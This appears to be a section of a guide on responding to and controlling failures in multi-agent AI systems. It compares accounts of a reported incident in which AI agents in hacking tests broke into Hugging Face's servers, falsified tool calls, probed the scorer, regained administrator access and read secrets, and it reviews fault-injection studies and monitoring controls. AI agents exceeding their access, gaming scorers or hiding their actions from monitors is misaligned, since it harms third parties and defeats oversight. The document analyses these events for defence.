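Anti-hacking laws may apply as well as reporting laws. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The obvious obstacle is that the law generally punishes intentional break-ins, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agents did.

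### Compare accounts from different sides

A company that investigates its own incident knows its systems best but also has the most to lose from the findings. Three groups published accounts of the July incident, and each had different evidence.

| Account | Main evidence | What it shows best | What it could not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers | What the agents touched, and when | Why the agents did it |
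| OpenAI | Its own logs, the agents' written reasoning, training records | The earlier warnings and the response | Whether OpenAI judged its own conduct fairly |
| Wijk and colleagues | Agents' transcripts and the message board | How the agents worked together, and why | How training led to the behaviour, and how well OpenAI responded |

The accounts agree on the main events. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The dates fit if the actions before 11 July were preparation.

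The damage looks larger when measured by how far the agents got than by what customer content they accessed. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the account in Schneier, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names suggested a connection with the hacking tests.

The accounts differ more on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a main reason was to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI agrees that many agents kept going for this reason after they had the answers.

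If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have removed much of the temptation by hiding them better. But that would not stop agents that already have the answers from trying to cover up how they got them. The outside investigation therefore added information that a company could use for prevention, even though OpenAI had the same transcripts.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

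Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

Shortly before the first visit, METR described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that standard with what the investigators got.

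| METR's standard | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers |
| Read complete transcripts | They had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board for 7–13 July |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
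| Judge whether the planned remedies address the cause | Out of scope |

OpenAI set the period to be studied, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and 19 July, when the agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the company's safeguards or how it had handled the incident. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June. They didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not check its claims.

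OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty; the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers didn't notice them lying but could not rule it out. A second model from another developer could have been a useful check.

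Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and agreeing on what to remove, but they stand by their conclusions.

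Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found gaps in OpenAI's own account as well. The account left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face had published code and evidence from its systems.

The report by Wijk and colleagues is good evidence of what the agents did and of the reasons they wrote down. It provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI responded well, because that was outside its scope. To answer that question, investigators would need to choose the dates and questions themselves, and someone other than the company under investigation would need the power to enforce their access.

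A small company can apply the same principle cheaply. The person who set up the invoice team's records agent should explain how it works, but someone else should decide why it failed. The investigator needs the bank statement, the logs and permission to ask why nobody had confirmed the account. If the loss is large, an outside accountant can take over.

### Show that the system is ready to restart

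OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after the outage. It had closed the flaw it knew about and removed the shared credentials. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but one succeeded about 35 hours later, early on 8 July. A few blocked attempts show that one route is closed, but agents that keep searching may find another.

| Before restarting, the company should be able to show that | On 7 July |
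|---|---|
| Somebody understands what the agents were doing, not just which flaw they used | The leaders of the response did not understand the message board |
| The fix covers other routes to the same result | Agents found another route within a day |
| A monitor would catch a repeat | OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not cover these tests |

The second response went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six computing environments that agents had started. They also blocked the hacking test from running anywhere in the company and began rebuilding the affected systems.

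Responders had to be this thorough because agents can use what earlier agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. If responders had removed only the running agents, later agents could have done the same.

Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. But on 29 July it found another saved version from the same family still in use, with little traffic, and shut that down too. A team that knows only which copies are busy can easily miss one like this, so it needs a complete list of copies and someone to check that list against what is running.

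OpenAI now approves restarts separately for each kind of work, with conditions on the environment, network access, instructions, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests don't restart automatically. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company also requires monitoring of written reasoning during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that use tools.

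OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had they been running. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a warning about a new incident would be, because OpenAI also says that during its investigation it improved its monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The monitor may still miss a different attack.

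OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Those rules address what went wrong between May and July more directly than a new monitor does, because staff had twice noticed the message board without one. As of the August report, OpenAI was still working on parts of this plan, and nobody outside the company had assessed it.

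For the invoice team, the finance director could require five things before payments to the affected supplier resume:

1. The investigator knows whether the records agent misread the letter or the letter was forged, or the company has a safeguard against both, such as the clerk's telephone call.
2. No other copy of the payment agent is running, such as a standby or a test version with access to the bank.
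3. Account B is gone from every place that could bring it back, including the bank's list of saved recipients and any scheduled transfers.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when someone gives it a copy of the 09:00 record.
5. A named clerk is watching the first payments and can stop them without asking anyone.

The first condition lets the company restart before the investigation is over. Once a clerk has confirmed account A by telephone, the company can resume processing the supplier's invoices, even if the supplier takes two days to say whether it sent the letter. The records agent should stay restricted for longer, until the investigator knows why it stored the wrong number. Until then, the agent can suggest changes of account, but only a clerk should be able to enter them.

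## Test the controls together and choose a set for a deployment

Before payments could restart, the monitor had to raise an alarm when given a copy of the 09:00 record. That test checks one control against one fault, but controls can also fail together. Suppose the payment program stops 90% of wrong account numbers and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. If their mistakes are independent, one wrong number in a hundred gets past both. But if both use the same list of confirmed accounts, and a faulty update adds account B to that list, both will accept payments to account B.

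The company can look for such weaknesses by causing faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Netflix regularly did this in its live services, as Gupta (2026) notes in *ReliabilityBench*.

### Inject one fault, then two

The invoice company should start with a copy of its system connected to a simulated bank:

1. Write down the expected behaviour. For example, if a wrong account enters the supplier records, no money goes to it, an alarm reaches a clerk within 15 minutes, and payments to other suppliers continue.
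2. Run the copy without a fault, to see how often the agents fail anyway and how often the controls stop healthy work.
3. Inject one fault and note the time.
4. Record when a control detects the fault, when the last harmful action goes out and when the system is correct again. These times should come from the harness and the simulated bank, not from the agents.
5. Repeat the test, because agents behave differently from run to run. Even after 20 runs without a wrong payment, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.
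6. Combine faults.

Fifteen faults make 105 pairs, too many for most companies to test. The most useful pairs are those in which one fault disables a control that should catch the other:

| First fault | Second fault | What should still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier records contain a wrong account | The monitor has stopped | The payment program holds the payment |
| The bank's reply gets lost | The harness restarts | The supplier receives one payment |
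| A forged letter arrives | The clerk who confirms accounts is on holiday | The change waits for the clerk's deputy |
| The supplier records contain a wrong account | Part of the provenance record is missing | The hold covers every payment that may have used the record |

A simulated bank may behave differently from the real one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends moving from simulation to a sandbox and then to a monitored pilot, according to InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*. In a pilot, the company could add an invented supplier whose "wrong" account also belongs to the company, so that it loses no money if the test fails.

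### What MAS-FIRE found

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems. They used three methods, none of which required changes to the systems' design:

| Method | Faults |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Two conflicting roles for one agent, an order to trust another agent unconditionally, a contradictory task, a vague task |
| Rewrite what an agent produces or remembers | An unworkable plan, missing key information, an invented fact, the wrong tool, a wrong value in a tool call, a malformed tool call, lost memory, an overloaded input |
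| Redirect messages | A message that returns to its sender, a message that arrives many times, a message that goes to unrelated agents |

MetaGPT writes programs in a fixed sequence of steps. In Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, a judge checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents work together on shopping tasks. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3.

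The main measure, the robustness score, is the share of tasks that a system still solves with the fault, out of those it solved without it:

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Order to trust another agent | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Conflicting roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague task | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | More than 89% |
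| Misdirected or repeated messages | More than 93% | Not tested, because it has no separate messaging component |

Jia and colleagues conclude that a loop of checking and correcting protects a system better than a fixed sequence does. This is plausible, but the two systems they compared also did different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. A shared message pool also helped. When key information was missing, MetaGPT still scored above 90% because its agents could look the information up in the pool. Camel, which has no such pool, scored about 67%.

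A stronger model helped with some faults and made others worse. When an agent in MetaGPT passed on an invented fact, the score was 45% with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often compared the claim with the original task. But when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer and then inserted mistakes, GPT-5 obeyed and almost always let them through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and corrected them. A company can't rely on a model ignoring bad instructions, so the final check on a payment should be a program that no agent's instructions can change.

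Three further measures track how often the system responds to a fault, how often the response fixes it, and how often the whole task then succeeds. For faults in tool calls, the systems responded in at least 85% of cases and every response fixed the call, but in the worst case just over 61% of those tasks succeeded. A test that checks only whether the call was fixed would miss the tasks that still failed.

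The first of these measures is not a detection rate, because it was 100% for the order to trust another agent even in MetaGPT, which then failed every task. The robustness score also has a weakness. The researchers ran each task only once without a fault, so an agent that solved a task by luck might fail it the next time even without a fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 33–38% of its tasks to begin with.

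Gupta tested single agents, but his results are relevant to test design. He reworded requests and made tools fail across 1,280 runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% under the heaviest rewording, so a company should vary its test invoices as well as the faults. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults, and one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52, but the difference could be due to chance.

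He also reports how often an agent succeeds on all of its repeated attempts at a task. If an agent handles 98% of invoices correctly and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 50 invoices in an hour right only about 36% of the time.

### Measure the response

Six measures describe how well a system responds to a fault. Suppose the hold after the 11:00 alarm takes six minutes to reach every affected payment, and the company finishes its repairs at 13:00.

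| Measure | Definition | Invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the fault to the alarm | 2 hours |
| Time to contain | From the alarm until the fault can do no further harm | 6 minutes |
| Time to recover | From the alarm until the state is correct and normal work resumes | 2 hours |
| Harm after the alarm | Harmful external effects that still occur | At most one wrong payment |
| Healthy work kept | Share of unaffected work that finishes on time without a rerun | 100%, if the hold covers only tainted payments |
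| False stops | Stops of healthy work | About 20 a day, if every alarm from the earlier monitor triggers a hold |

A company should report all six, because improving one can make another worse. Stopping all the agents at every alarm would contain faults quickly but keep little healthy work.

If a fault causes harm at a steady rate,

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to contain).

If the system makes 5 wrong payments an hour and containment takes six minutes (0.1 hours) after detection, detecting the failure after two hours results in 5 × (2 + 0.1) = 10.5 wrong payments. Detecting it after 15 minutes results in 5 × (0.25 + 0.1) = 1.75. Cutting containment time from six minutes to three would prevent only 0.25 wrong payments, so this company should work on detection first.

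The formula assumes that harm begins as soon as the fault does. But the invoice team's payments wait before they go out, which is why only six had gone out by 11:00. With detection after 15 minutes, the company would have held the affected invoices at 09:21, before any money left. The formula also doesn't help with harm that happens all at once, such as the deletion of a database, because a company has to prevent that kind of harm.

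Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, proposes a single measure, the mean time to recovery for agentic systems. For each fault, it takes the time from t_f to t_r, when the agents work coherently again, and averages the results. Or defines t_f as the moment of detection, but later splits the same interval into three parts:

recovery time = time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

The invoice team recovered in two hours by the first definition and in four by the second. A company that uses the first could leave a fault unnoticed for a week and still report a fast recovery.

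Averages can hide serious cases too. Suppose the payment agent has one fault that takes three hours to repair, and the report writer has 100 that take a minute each. MTTR-A averages each agent's repair times, then averages those results, which gives about 90 minutes. The average over all 101 faults is under three minutes. Because a few slow human approvals can distort an average, Or suggests using the median. Here the median is one minute, which hides the only fault that affected payments.

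Or also combines recovery time with the mean time between faults:

normalised recovery ratio = 1 − MTTR-A / mean time between faults.

With 40 hours between faults, a two-hour recovery gives a ratio of 0.95 and a four-hour recovery gives 0.90. Under the assumptions of his model, Or proves that this ratio never exceeds the long-run share of time in which the agents work coherently. But coherent agents can still be wrong, as the invoice team's agents were when they all agreed on account B. Or's test used 200 runs with simulated faults, so it shows that software can measure these delays, not that agents recover from real mistakes. MTTR-A is useful for comparing repairs of the same kind of fault, as long as the company reports detection time separately.

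### Let software close the loop

Software can also respond without waiting for a person. The usual design is a loop that monitors the system, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (2023) traces this loop to IBM in 2004. In the invoice team, such a loop could detect three payments to a new account, trace them to one record, select a hold and apply it.

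Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, give every agent its own loop. Each agent collects three kinds of signal about the others: signs of normal work (S), signs of unusual behaviour (D) and signs of a known attack (P). Once it has enough, it calculates a threat score. With equal weights,

k = (D + P − S) / (D + P + S).

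If S is 2, D is 5 and P is 3, the score is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent then updates its trust in the other agent, which equals α / (α + β), where α counts evidence of good behaviour and β counts evidence of bad behaviour. A score that indicates danger adds mostly to β. The agents also share their opinions with randomly chosen peers, so the whole group soon avoids an agent that behaves badly.

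The researchers altered 20% of messages and measured how much of the lost performance each system regained. For example, a system whose score falls from 90 to 60 and climbs back to 87 has regained 90% of the loss. With GPT-4o, their system regained 93.4%, compared with 19.3% for the best alternative. In another test, the group identified the one malicious agent in 94% of trials with trust scores and 18% without them.

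Two patterns in the results give reason to doubt these figures. In a table on a cooperative cooking game, every non-zero baseline score with a faulty agent equals the fault-free score multiplied by 0.5, 0.6, 0.65 or 0.7, apart from rounding. Measured scores are unlikely to follow such a pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it. The results for altered messages and for a malicious agent are also identical to one decimal place (a 4.8% loss and 93.4% recovery), although the faults are different. Darabi and colleagues report no recovery times and no rate of false stops.

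The paper acknowledges that old evidence never expires. Suppose an agent starts with 20 points of good evidence and 1 of bad, so its trust is 0.95. If each assessment then gives a threat score of 0.6, and the scaling factor in the update is 5, it takes 21 assessments for trust to fall below one half. If the agent starts with 1 point of each, its trust falls to 0.35 after a single assessment. The records agent might have done months of good work before 09:00. Even if the other agents had stopped trusting it at once, the payment agent would still have read the wrong number from the supplier records.

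A complicated loop also needs evidence that it works better than a simple one. Banu (2026) points out in *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* that researchers rarely compare biologically inspired designs with simpler alternatives. For the invoice team, the simple alternative is a fixed rule that holds payments to any unconfirmed account.

Speed is the best argument for automatic response. If a clerk takes half an hour to answer an alarm, an automatic hold prevents 2.5 wrong payments. *Bio-inspired Agentic Self-healing Framework for Resilient Distributed Computing Continuum Systems* (2026) reports that computing networks recovered automatically within tens of seconds, faster than any on-call employee could restore them.

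But an automatic repair loop could also respond quickly to a problem that doesn't exist. Agents tried to fix such a problem in an experiment described in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). One agent invented a contact list, and another created an empty file with a name that implied 93 contacts. The other agents concluded that someone had damaged a real list, and they all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that it had never existed.

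Loops can also work against each other. *Autonomy Loops for Monitoring, Operational Data Analytics, Feedback, and Response* (2024) warns that fully decentralised planning can become unstable. In the invoice team, one loop might hold payments while another responds to the growing queue by starting a second payment agent.

The company should therefore automate responses that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as holding one supplier's payments. A person should decide whether to use a response that could itself do harm, such as paying a supplier again, rewriting the records or lifting a hold. Waiting for this human check will raise the average recovery time (MTTR-A), so judging staff by that measure would give them a reason to skip it.

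### What deployed systems have

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent official report on controls for these systems. The team wrote it at the Gradient Institute for the same Australian department, which published it on 10 August. The report catalogues controls, and the team consulted ten people about industry practice, but they did not count how many organisations use each control.

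They sort deployments by who has authority over the agents. One organisation may govern them all, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The invoice company controls all five of its agents, but it can't make the bank return money or the supplier confirm a letter, so it needs agreements with both before anything goes wrong.

For systems that one organisation governs, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests structured handoffs, different models, agents that keep the group on task, and checkpoints. These are reasonable options, but they vary in value. Different models often make the same mistakes, and restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse a payment that an agent has already made.

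Most evidence about which controls organisations have in place comes from individual products and incidents. For example, approval pauses in some agent frameworks let other actions through, and OpenAI ran its hacking tests without monitors of the models' written reasoning. These cases show that important controls are missing even in widely used products and at a leading developer, but they don't show what share of companies could trace and hold tainted work.

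*Enterprise AI Agent Failures Compound Across Systems* (Cross, 2026) cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that governance failures will lead about 40% of enterprises to demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027. This is a guess about future decisions and doesn't describe the controls those enterprises have now.

### A read-only research team

Suppose a team of agents searches the web and a company's internal documents to write reports. It can't send money or change files, so most of its mistakes do harm only when someone relies on them.

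| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| Give the agents stored copies of approved web pages, not direct access to the web | A request that should only read a page can sometimes change it |
| Let web agents pass notes to the agents that read confidential documents, but let nothing go back | An agent with access to both could put a secret into a web address |
| Reject any claim without a source | In the 95 failed runs, provenance was the most direct control more often than any other |
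| Have a person open the sources of the main claims before anyone acts on them | A source may exist but not support the claim |
| Set a budget and a stopping rule | Agents can keep asking one another questions indefinitely |

The first control addresses an incident Cross reports, in which OpenAI's agents had read-only internet access but edited a German programming wiki using GET requests. Browsers normally use these requests to fetch pages. Blocking other types of request would not have stopped the edits.

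This team doesn't need quarantine software or staff on call at night. If somebody finds a fault, the company can discard the notes and run the task again. It should keep a list of who received each report so it can send a correction.

### The invoice team

| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| A clerk confirms each new account by telephone, and the payment program pays only confirmed accounts | This catches both misread digits and forged letters, for about ten minutes of work a day |
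| The harness makes each payment's key from the ledger's invoice number | The bank can recognise a repeat after a lost reply or a restart |
| A program checks the bank statement every 15 minutes for accounts the company has never paid before | It doesn't use the list of confirmed accounts, so an error in that list can't disable both checks |
| An alarm automatically holds everything that came from the suspect record | In AIRLOCK's tests, a simple hold of this kind stopped all harmful actions after the alarm and kept 94% of healthy work |
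| Only people can lift a hold or pay an invoice again | A mistaken hold delays a payment, but a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover |
| The company injects faults every month and after each change of model or instructions | A monitor that suits one model can raise many false alarms on another |

If the bank shows each transfer immediately, the statement check detects a wrong payment within 15 minutes. Containing it takes another six minutes, so the formula gives at most 1.75 wrong payments, even when the clerk's check has failed.

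The company can leave out the three-agent vote, which would prevent only about one more error every four years than a single reviewer would. It can also leave out AIRLOCK's minimum cut, because a hold on the tainted payments already doesn't affect payments to other suppliers.

### Agents with wide computer access

Agents that write software or manage servers can run almost any command, so nobody can list all the harmful actions in advance. They may also look for ways around a control.

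| Control | Reason |
|---|---|
| A separate, disposable machine for each task, with no shared services and no outside connection unless the task needs one | OpenAI's agents turned a shared package service into a message board |
| A gateway that keeps the credentials and grants short permissions | Agents can't copy or leak a password they never receive |
| Logs that the agents can't reach, and monitors that check both actions and written reasoning | Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts from the July tests |
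| An automatic pause after a serious alarm, which only a person can lift | OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop them |
| Human approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo | People who see many prompts approve most dangerous commands |
| A complete list of running copies, scheduled jobs and credentials, and regular practice in shutting them all down | OpenAI at first overlooked a little-used version of its model when it shut down the others |
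| Tests by people who did not build the controls and who try to get around them | Accidental faults, like those in MAS-FIRE, don't show what a determined agent could do |

In *MA-Mesh* (2026), a language model decides which agents review one another's work and by what criteria. For agents with wide access, people should approve the review plan and keep it where no agent can edit it, since corrupted instructions caused some of the worst damage in the MAS-FIRE tests.

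This set costs much more than the other two, mainly because someone has to be available whenever the agents run. A company that can't provide this should run the agents only during working hours, or reduce their access until a smaller set of controls is enough.
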